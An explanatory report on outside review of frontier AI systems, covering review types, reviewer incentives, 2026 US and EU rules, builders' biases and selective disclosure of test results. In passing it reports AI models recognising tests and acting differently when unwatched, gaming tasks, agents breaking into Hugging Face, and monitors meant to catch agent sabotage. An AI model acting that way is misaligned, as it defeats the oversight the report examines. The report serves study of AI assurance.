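# Independent review of large autonomous systems, and how developers' incentives shape the evidence

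## What an independent review is and who takes part

An independent review of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the argument that it is safe, by a person or body outside the developer. The developer is the organisation that built the system, including its managers and staff. The reviewer, which may be a nonprofit, consultancy or government institute, examines the developer's evidence and reaches its own conclusion. Outsiders have long checked company accounts and consumer products, but they have reviewed AI systems for only a few years, on terms that vary from one engagement to the next.

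The reviewer is at a disadvantage because the developer knows far more about the system, chose what to measure before the reviewer arrived, and gains from a favourable verdict. As a result, the evidence can mislead even if nobody lies. In a hypothetical case, a developer runs 40 tests, gets worrying results in 5 and hands over only the other 35, so every result the reviewer sees is genuine. This is selective disclosure, which means showing true evidence that favours a conclusion and leaving out evidence that does not.

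The usual remedy is access to non-public information, meaning material the developer holds and outsiders cannot see, such as training records, incident logs and internal reviews. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They don't think publishing everything would fix this, because some details are legitimately confidential and many take an expert to interpret. So someone has to examine the material on everyone else's behalf. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do this, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

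### Five kinds of review

People use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" almost interchangeably. The differences matter because people can easily mistake a good result in one kind of review for an answer to a question that the review didn't address.

A model test is the narrowest kind of review. An AI model is the trained program at the core of a system. A tester gives it questions or tasks and scores what it does. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and others for bad behaviour, such as lying. Both show only how the model behaved under the test's conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it is very difficult to learn much from the results about what happens outside the specific settings of the test.

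Reviewing a risk report is a different job, in which the reviewer asks whether the report's conclusion follows from its evidence. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its systems pose. A safety case is a more formal, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of this industry body's member developers, describes such a "holistic review" as tracing the reasoning from test results to safety conclusion and looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

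Reviewers should spend much of their effort on the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. For example, a report might conclude that an agent could not do serious damage unnoticed because a monitor reads all its actions. That conclusion depends on the monitor missing none of them. A reviewer can put assumptions like this into an assurance checklist, whose items the developer must confirm or deny in writing.

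Reading the argument does not establish whether the evidence supporting it is sound. The Forum concedes that a review of test methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test. To catch those, the reviewer needs a back-check, a second, independent check of a sample of results already reported. The Forum's nearest equivalent is replication testing, which commonly focuses on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

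An audit against a standard compares what the developer did with a written rule. The rule may be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety framework, which describes how the developer will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers the last case, in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its framework. This is useful because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing. But a company can pass the audit by complying perfectly with a weak framework.

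Brundage and colleagues want "audit" to mean a broader review, one that covers both the developer's claims and its practices and has deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. They say level 1 is the peak of current practice and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 can an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer, so by their scale no AI review available in January 2026 could do so.

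An incident investigation starts from a harm or a near miss and works backwards to what happened and why the safeguards failed. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, did this in August 2026 after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody has to argue about whether the behaviour could occur outside a test, which is a great advantage. An investigation reveals much less about how many similar events went unnoticed, and the investigator depends on the logs the developer kept.

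An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the developer's organization with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can ask about day-to-day work, including things that nobody thought to write down. However, this access does not guarantee independence. Someone who shares an office with the staff for months may come to see the project as they do, and the public has no easy way to tell whether that has happened.

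Some outside work is not review. The Forum lists "supplementation", where an outsider contributes expertise or extra labor, as one function of third-party assessment, but says it is less about evaluating safety claims. A contractor who helps build a test should not later be counted as an independent check on it.

### Why long-running agents are harder to review

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools with little supervision. Unlike a laboratory that crash-tests car seats, a reviewer testing an agent cannot assume that the released version matches the tested one, or that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

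OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen is more reassuring on one point, as he sees pretty strong evidence that when current AIs game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. If Selsam is right, that evidence is weaker to the extent that it comes from settings a model could recognise as a test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, summed up the difficulty as "a mess" because each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several agents together, brings in more sources of variation.

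The volume of records also makes review difficult. Agents leave logs of their actions and often a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents and each leaves 200 pages a day. A reviewer who reads 400 pages a day would need 500 days to get through one day's output. Sampling helps find common problems but does little to find rare ones. If one run in 10,000 contains something alarming, a reviewer who reads 500 runs at random has about a 5% chance of seeing even one such run. (All these numbers are invented.) Another AI model can read the records, but then somebody has to review that model too.

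The riskiest use of a new model may be internal. Before release, a developer can use the model for its own coding and research, perhaps with wider permissions than any customer would get. A review timed to the public launch can therefore come after months of exposure. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never reaches an external product, and they want audits to cover internal use. They also warn that changes to the model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold.

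### The parties and what each wants

The developer wants a favourable verdict quickly and without leaks, though it usually also wants to find real problems before its customers do. It also tends to set the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for evaluating its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

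Staff are part of the developer, but their interests are not identical to the company's. Many have put years of work into the system and have a good deal of money at stake, and some have doubts about it. A withheld concern is a doubt that someone inside the company does not tell the reviewer. Whistleblower law protects some of those who speak up. A sincere concern is one that the speaker believes, whether or not it is correct, so a reviewer has to judge sincerity and correctness separately.

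A reviewer has an interest in being invited back as well as in being right. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies, and that some people on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the same pressures presumably act on evaluators who disclose nothing. These pressures would be hard to remove because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, observed that people with the right expertise will probably have met those they assess.

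Developers can also influence a review through editorial control, which is the power to change, approve or block what the reviewer publishes. A reviewer under that control may know something important and be unable to publish it.

The funder pays for the work. It is often the developer, which gives the reviewer a reason to think about being hired again. A philanthropic funder may want to help establish a field of evaluators, while an insurer wants to know what risk it is taking on. Governments want warning of serious danger and expertise they may lack, but they don't necessarily want responsibility for the verdict. California's new laws on AI auditors, for example, have the state announce that it endorses neither the auditors nor the AI systems. The public bears the consequences but takes no part in the review. It mostly wants to know whether the system is safe, which is among the questions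 these reviews are least able to answer directly.

### From informal pilots to the 2026 pledges

In 2024 METR published a clarification that it had not audited anything, because some people had mistaken its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits. METR called that work "informal pilots" or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of it. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision. Access was also limited. The GPT-4 testers, who were then part of the Alignment Research Center, had early versions of the model, could not train it further for the tasks, and never had the final version that OpenAI released.

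By August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had described a range of outside assessments that its members used or were considering, and had noted that no technical standards existed. The US government became involved again the next year. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, creating a voluntary pre-release review of certain frontier models, the most capable ones.

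The larger promises came in September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems had acted in ways their developers did not expect. In the middle of the month, Anthropic announced what NPR described as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's tools to companies under a separate business relationship, and neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Employee-like access is far greater than what METR had with GPT-4, but it is much less clear whether the people with that access are independent enough to use it well.

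On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external reviewer. The external reviewer is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. But the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies themselves will meet to develop the standards.

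Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune column with the tagline "Who audits the AI auditors?", alleges a giant loophole in the deal. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and so she has a stake in the answer.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent audits, though the requirement has not started yet. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires independent audits.

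Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire a third party for an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. To qualify, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (or have started to) and have had revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. The main terms are these:

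- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist on confidentiality and on-site reading, and may restrict note-taking.
- The report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess internal controls in detail.
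- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for them allow.

This audit checks the developer against a standard, much of which is a framework the developer writes itself. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that also promotes the developer's products could serve as the auditor. The developer must also send a state agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

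Neither of California's two laws, both signed in September 2026, requires developers to undergo independent review. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require a developer to engage one or to have an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do have a mild incentive to be audited, because an audit that follows an identified standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

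AB 1405 puts its duties on the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, and their reports must describe anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead. The reporting duty may be the most useful provision in either law, because it prevents auditors from presenting a partial audit as complete.

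The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of complying with it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that under Appendix 3.5, signatories must ensure that independent external evaluators test their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Signatories must also submit a report on each model before release, which should cover external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

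The European appendix calls for model tests and the Illinois Act calls for a compliance audit, but neither requires an outsider to judge whether the developer's overall argument about risk is sound.

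## Why committed builders misjudge their own project

A reviewer who judges the developer's whole argument has to consider that the people who wrote it may be honest but wrong. Psychologists have described several ways in which people who have spent years on a project come to believe things about it that the evidence does not support. Some of the most famous findings have held up poorly, so a reviewer should know which ones to rely on.

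### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means holding evidence for an unwelcome conclusion to a higher standard than evidence for a welcome one. People usually look for reasons to support their beliefs, but they stop looking when the evidence favours the conclusion they want. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a fake medical test, a strip of paper that never changed colour in saliva. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant good news.

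An AI developer could bias its results by checking failed tests more carefully than passed ones. Suppose a model fails a test for deceptive behaviour, and the engineers spend three days looking for a fault in the test. They find one, because tests often have faults. When the model passes the next test, nobody looks for a fault. The faults the engineers fix are real, but those that produce false passes remain, so the results drift towards passing. A reviewer can ask how much work went into checking the passing results.

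### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a chosen course of action as its results get worse. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students each play a financial officer at a struggling company. About half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the rest learned that another officer had already chosen. Staw then showed the students five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

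*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that among students who had chosen which division to fund, those who then saw bad results put 64.8% of the new money into the same division, while those who saw good results put in 46.0%. The usual explanation is self-justification. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting a mistake, so people spend more, hoping to prove themselves right.

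Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's materials to marketing decisions and ran seven comparisons. In five of them, the students with bad results reinvested less than those with good results, and the other two differences were not statistically significant. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers. Responsibility for the first choice made no difference, and people gave more to the division that was doing well. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice, and this omission might matter if self-justification drives the effect.

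Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, found partial support for escalation of commitment among 400 participants. After bad results, people who had made the first choice gave it $8.41 million on average, against $6.99 million from people who had inherited it. But people who had made the choice gave it more, $11.49 million, after good results. The original pattern may depend on real stakes. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

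A reviewer can therefore expect insiders to favour a plan they chose, but shouldn't assume that bad results will make them more committed to it. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students lacked the information to tell which division was the better investment, so putting more money into the failing one was not clearly a mistake. Similarly, a developer that continues training after an alarming result may be escalating its commitment or may have a good reason, and the reviewer has to examine that reason.

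### Overvaluing what one has made

People also tend to value things more when they built them themselves. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) had some students assemble a plain storage box and others inspect an identical, preassembled one. All the students then bid their own money for the box. Builders bid $0.78 on average and inspectors bid $0.48.

The gap was larger for origami. Beginners bid $0.23 for the frogs and cranes they had folded, while other people bid $0.05 for the same objects and $0.27 for expert-made ones. In a small follow-up with 14 students, the folders expected other students to bid about as much as they themselves had. This result is the most relevant to a reviewer because it suggests that the makers did not know they were being generous.

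The IKEA effect disappeared when people took their creation apart or left it unfinished. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original finding and attributes it to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. The finding may not carry over from a paper frog to an AI system that hundreds of people built. If it does, attachment would be strongest once a model is finished, which is about when its developer writes the risk report.

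### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky named in 1979, is the habit of underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. They argued that planners base their forecasts on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman later described working on a team that was writing a school curriculum. Its members, including him, all guessed that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when he made his own guess, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight years.

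In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

The finding that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take has a better record than the finding on escalation. *Backward planning* lists studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues also found that people do not underestimate how long other people will take. Risk reports often contain schedules, such as a promise that a better monitor will be ready before the next model is, so an outside reviewer may judge those better than the team that has to meet them.

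### Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation

All of this assumes that builders mean what they say, but Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, doubts that they always do. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%.

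Flyvbjerg distinguishes two causes, optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. Planners with optimism bias honestly believe their own low figures. In strategic misrepresentation, planners deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved. The 2002 paper favoured strategic misrepresentation, mainly because estimates had not improved in 70 years, and it argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes.

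That argument is weaker than it looks, because people can repeat an honest mistake for decades if they change jobs before the final cost is known, and the curriculum expert had not learned even from a record he knew well. Lovallo and Kahneman accordingly gave honest delusion more weight in *Delusions of Success* (2003). Eliasson and Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013) that overruns can appear without bias or lying. If ten planners make honest but imprecise estimates and the government funds the project with the lowest estimated cost, it will tend to pick one whose estimate was too low. Other critics object that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate one starts from and on later changes to the project. Flyvbjerg himself later argued that honest delusion and misrepresentation both contribute, and that misrepresentation matters more where political pressure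 is high.

Sincere overconfidence and salesmanship can look identical from outside. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. He may have believed the prediction, but it also helped to sell cars and shares.

Optimism, misrepresentation and selection need different remedies. An honest optimist wants to be right, so showing them the record of similar projects may help. Someone who is misrepresenting the risk already knows that record and will look for a more flattering one, so the reviewer needs measurements the developer does not control, and false statements must have consequences. The developer's internal forecasts can help tell the two apart. If the staff gave each other the same low estimate they gave the reviewer, they probably believed it. If they planned internally for something much worse, optimism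 probably doesn't explain the estimate. When the developer has picked the option that scored best, that option needs a fresh test, because its score may have been partly luck.

### How often project managers shade their reports

Software projects offer closer evidence, because managers regularly report on their own work to people who know less about it. Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers in 2007. According to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, they found that more than 60% of the reports they examined were biased, generally towards optimism. Optimistic bias was about twice as common as pessimistic bias. A manager might make a project look worse than it is to get more staff or to avoid blame later, so a reviewer can't just mark every report down by a fixed amount.

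*Biased project status reports*, which draws on a survey of 91 professionals in government agencies, found more shading of reports in projects that were large, important and poorly controlled. Much of frontier AI development fits that description. In MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, which suggested that people who take more risks or have higher career ambitions are more likely to misreport. Optimistic people also tend to give rosier reports, so optimism bias and deliberate shading can occur in the same office and even the same report.

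These studies rely largely on what people admit about their own reporting. Some respondents presumably under-report their bias, so the true rate could be higher. But "biased" covers anything from a hopeful adjective to a concealed failure, and these surveys can't establish how many of the reports would have misled a careful reader.

### Attachment inside an AI developer

Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Staff who still hold shares lose money if a safety finding delays a product.

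Belief in the mission can have a similar effect on people who don't care about money. Anthropic has argued publicly since 2023 that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. This may be correct, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to see delay itself as dangerous, and so to want the evidence to support going ahead.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also publicly expressed rivalry with Google. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023, he said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

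Builders' identification with their system is harder to document. The best-known case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. But he is one unusual person, and his attachment brought him into conflict with his employer rather than leading him to defend its product. The idea that engineers more commonly come to trust a model because they helped shape it is conjecture.

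It is also conjecture that any of these motives has changed the conclusion of a particular risk report. The evidence is about students, bridges and government software, and it is reasonable to extend it to AI companies. But a reviewer who finds that a safety lead owns shares has only found a reason to check the work, and reviewers have biases too.

### What committed builders get right

Committed builders usually know the system better than anyone else. They know which tests were hard to run and which results surprised them, and a reviewer who discounts all of that knowledge because it comes from the builders will do a worse review. Builders may also care most about safety. Some joined because they were worried about AI, and they would have to live with any disaster the system caused.

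Having a stake in a project does not determine what a person will conclude about it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Builders of the same system can also disagree about its risks. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's working engineers estimated a far higher chance of losing a shuttle than its managers did.

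This objection is right about builders' knowledge but only partly right about their judgement. The curriculum expert was the only person in the room who knew how such projects turned out, but that knowledge didn't improve his forecast. Caring about the outcome doesn't obviously help either, since the thesis students surely cared about finishing. The reviewer should therefore rely heavily on builders for facts, including unwelcome facts about earlier projects, but adjust the builders' forecasts.

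### Remedies for honest error

Reference-class comparison forecasts how a project will go from how similar projects went. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, gives Kahneman and Lovallo's steps. The forecaster collects similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. Flyvbjerg simplified this by comparing predicted and actual costs across a large sample, so that a planner can add a standard correction to a new estimate.

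For AI, the most useful reference class may be the developer's own earlier releases. Suppose 3 of 8 releases needed an emergency change to their safeguards within a month, and the developer's new risk report gives the next release a 5% chance of needing one. The reviewer would start near 38% and ask what is different this time. There may be a good answer, since models and safeguards change quickly and 8 releases are not many. The reviewer should choose the class before seeing how its members turned out, because someone who knows the outcomes can easily find a class that supports almost any forecast.

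Recording predictions before a test makes it harder to reinterpret the result. Suppose an agent asks permission before a risky action in 88% of runs. Its builders could sincerely call this encouraging for an early version. That would be harder if they had written the week before that they expected at least 97% and would worry about anything under 95%. The record needs a date, a probability and an exact description of what would count as a miss.

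A stopping rule fixed in advance states which result would halt training or delay a release, and who makes the call. Experiments on escalation of commitment have found that setting a limit beforehand can reduce it. It may also help if the person who applies the rule did not approve the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this separation in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Making people answer for how they reached a decision has done worse. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce its benefits. A developer can rewrite a stopping rule when it is due to be applied, so the reviewer should keep a dated copy.

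The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, asks a team to imagine that its project has already failed and to write down why. Each member writes alone before anyone speaks. Because the task is to find problems, people with doubts have a respectable way to voice them. A premortem is less likely to correct the team's forecast. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) found that people who were asked to describe how a task could go badly largely ignored this when predicting when they would finish. A reviewer should use a premortem to collect possible failures to investigate, and get their probabilities from another source.

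### How far a poor forecasting record should move the reviewer

Suppose a developer's safety team has made 10 forecasts at 90% confidence, and 6 came true. The team now says it is 90% confident that a new monitor will catch a certain kind of misbehaviour. These numbers are invented.

Bad luck is a possible explanation but not a likely one. If the team's 90% forecasts really came true nine times in ten, it would get 6 or fewer right out of 10 only about 1.3% of the time. The reviewer shouldn't simply replace 90% with 60%, though, because 10 forecasts are a small sample. A reasonable compromise is to treat prior trust in the team's stated confidence as if it were a number of past forecasts, *w*, of which 90% came true, and then add the real record:

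revised confidence = (0.9 × *w* + 6) / (*w* + 10)

| Prior trust in the stated 90% | *w* | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| Moderate | 10 | 75% |
| Strong | 40 | 84% |

Overconfident forecasts are common, so the strong starting point would need some justification. With moderate trust, the chance that the monitor claim is false rises from 10% to 25%. The effect grows when an argument depends on several claims. If a safety case depends on four independent claims, each stated at 90%, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. At 75% each, it is about 32%.

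The reviewer should look at the four misses before using any of these figures. If a single faulty test caused all of them, they are closer to one mistake than four. If they concerned launch dates, they may have little bearing on forecasts about a monitor. The reviewer should also check who picked the 10 forecasts, since selective disclosure can make a track record look better, just as it can with test results. The correction applies to the team's predictions, not its measurements. If the monitor has caught 470 of 500 planted cases, a poor forecasting record doesn't change that count, but it is a reason to doubt the team's confidence that the monitor will do as well on cases nobody planted.

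## How selective evidence misleads a reviewer

A count such as 470 of 500 planted cases caught can be accurate and still mislead a reviewer. The developer might have planted only the kinds of case its monitor handles well, or run the exercise four times and reported the best run. Staff may sincerely believe they chose the most representative result, but the reviewer gets an inflated figure either way.

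### Where selection can enter

Suppose a developer wants to show that its monitor catches sabotage by an agent. It could test the monitor on crude sabotage, such as deleting a database, but never on a subtle flaw slipped into working code. Every result would be true, but the reviewer would not learn whether the monitor catches subtle sabotage, which should worry them most.

The choice of when to stop testing can also produce false positives, even if nobody invents any data. A standard significance test gives a false positive 5% of the time if the team looks at the data once. If the team looks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result, the rate rises to about 14%.

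When a team writes its report, it may have several complete runs but room for only one. It can nearly always find a respectable reason to pick the best. The earlier runs may have used an old prompt, or a server may have been slow that day.

An overall detection rate can mislead a reviewer when most of the test cases are easy. Suppose a monitor caught 980 of 1,000 planted cases, which the report gives as 98%. If 950 of the cases were easy and the monitor caught them all, it caught only 30 of the 50 hard ones, or 60%. The developer can print the 98% on the first page and put the 60% in an appendix or omit it.

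The person who presents this evidence to the reviewer may know only the 98%. They will answer every question honestly, and a reviewer who watches for evasion will find none.

### Why silence ought to give the developer away

Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, withholding bad results should not work. Suppose a developer has a test score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and wants the reviewer to think the score is high. The developer can show the score or withhold it, but can't fake it.

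1. If the reviewer treats silence as uninformative, they guess the average, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing its score.
2. The reviewer realises that silent developers must have a 1, 2 or 3, and guesses 2. Now a developer with a 3 does better by showing it.
3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, so the reviewer guesses 1.5, and a developer with a 2 speaks up.
4. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and the reviewer knows what their silence means.

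Economists call it unravelling when every developer except the worst volunteers its evidence because silence would look like bad news. If this worked reliably, reviewers would hardly need powers to demand evidence. But the argument assumes that disclosure has no downside for the developer, that the reviewer knows the developer has a score, and that the reviewer reads silence as bad news. AI developers can often give a decent reason for silence, such as the security risk of describing a safeguard in detail. And a reviewer who has never heard of a test cannot notice that its result is missing.

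Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when the developer might have no result to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, and the reviewer can't tell whether it did. Developers with a 3, 4 or 5 will show their scores, while those with a 1 or 2 will stay silent, as will those that ran no test. The reviewer's best guess at a silent developer's score is now about 2.6. Two in seven of the silent developers are hiding a bad score, and the reviewer rates them too high and the other five, on average, too low.

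A developer finds it harder to hide a bad result when the reviewer has less reason to believe that no test took place. If the chance that there was no test is only 10%, a developer that scored 2 does better by showing its score, and only developers that scored 1 stay silent. A reviewer should therefore find out whether a test took place before asking how it went. Once a developer has confirmed in writing that it ran the test, it can no longer pass as one that has no result. But the reviewer shouldn't be too forgiving of developers that really didn't test, or developers will learn not to test.

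In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) examined whether people read silence as bad news. In their laboratory game, a sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Everyone knew that the sender had a number, so the sender could not use Dye's excuse of having nothing to report, and in theory a receiver who heard nothing should have guessed 1.

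Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender reported nothing, so senders could benefit from withholding a low number. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average. Professional reviewers are presumably more suspicious than laboratory volunteers, but they do few reviews and seldom find out what a developer left out, so they get very little of the feedback that might teach them how suspicious to be.

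### The best of ten runs

Best-of-many reporting is selective disclosure in its simplest numerical form. Suppose an agent's true pass rate on a safety test is 80%, and the measured rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer does 10 runs and reports the best one. If the runs are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate:

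80 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 87.7%

If the developer had promised a pass rate of at least 85%, the number of runs would largely decide whether it appeared to keep the promise. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Runs | Expected best result | Chance that the best reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 87.7% | 82% |
| 20 | 89.3% | 97% |

A reviewer who thinks a figure of 88% came from a single run will put the true rate at about 88%, give or take 5 points. A reviewer who knows it was the best of ten runs will subtract 7.7 points and get about 80%. This corrected estimate is more precise than one from a single run, because the best of ten has a standard deviation of only about 2.9 points. So the developer does more damage by hiding the number of runs than by picking the best one. The average of all ten would be more precise still, with a standard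 deviation of about 1.6 points.

The correction also depends on how much the runs vary, which a reviewer cannot learn from one selected result. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 5, picking the best of ten runs would add only about 3 points.

### Antidepressant trials that went missing

One measurement of this kind of distortion comes from medicine. Drug companies must register a trial with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand if they want to use it to get a drug approved, so the FDA knows about trials that no journal published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, with the articles in medical journals.

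The FDA had 74 trials on file and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and only 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 of 51 presented as positive. American Medical News (2008) reported the contrast as 94% positive in the literature against 51% in the FDA's analysis.

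Antidepressants did better than placebo in the FDA's data, but the published articles made their average benefit look about a third larger. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Perhaps nobody involved thought they were hiding anything.

An AI reviewer should pay particular attention to the 11 trials that the FDA judged negative but the articles presented as positive. These trials were published, so a reader who only checked that every trial had led to an article would have found nothing wrong with them. The reader would have had to compare each article's conclusion with the FDA's.

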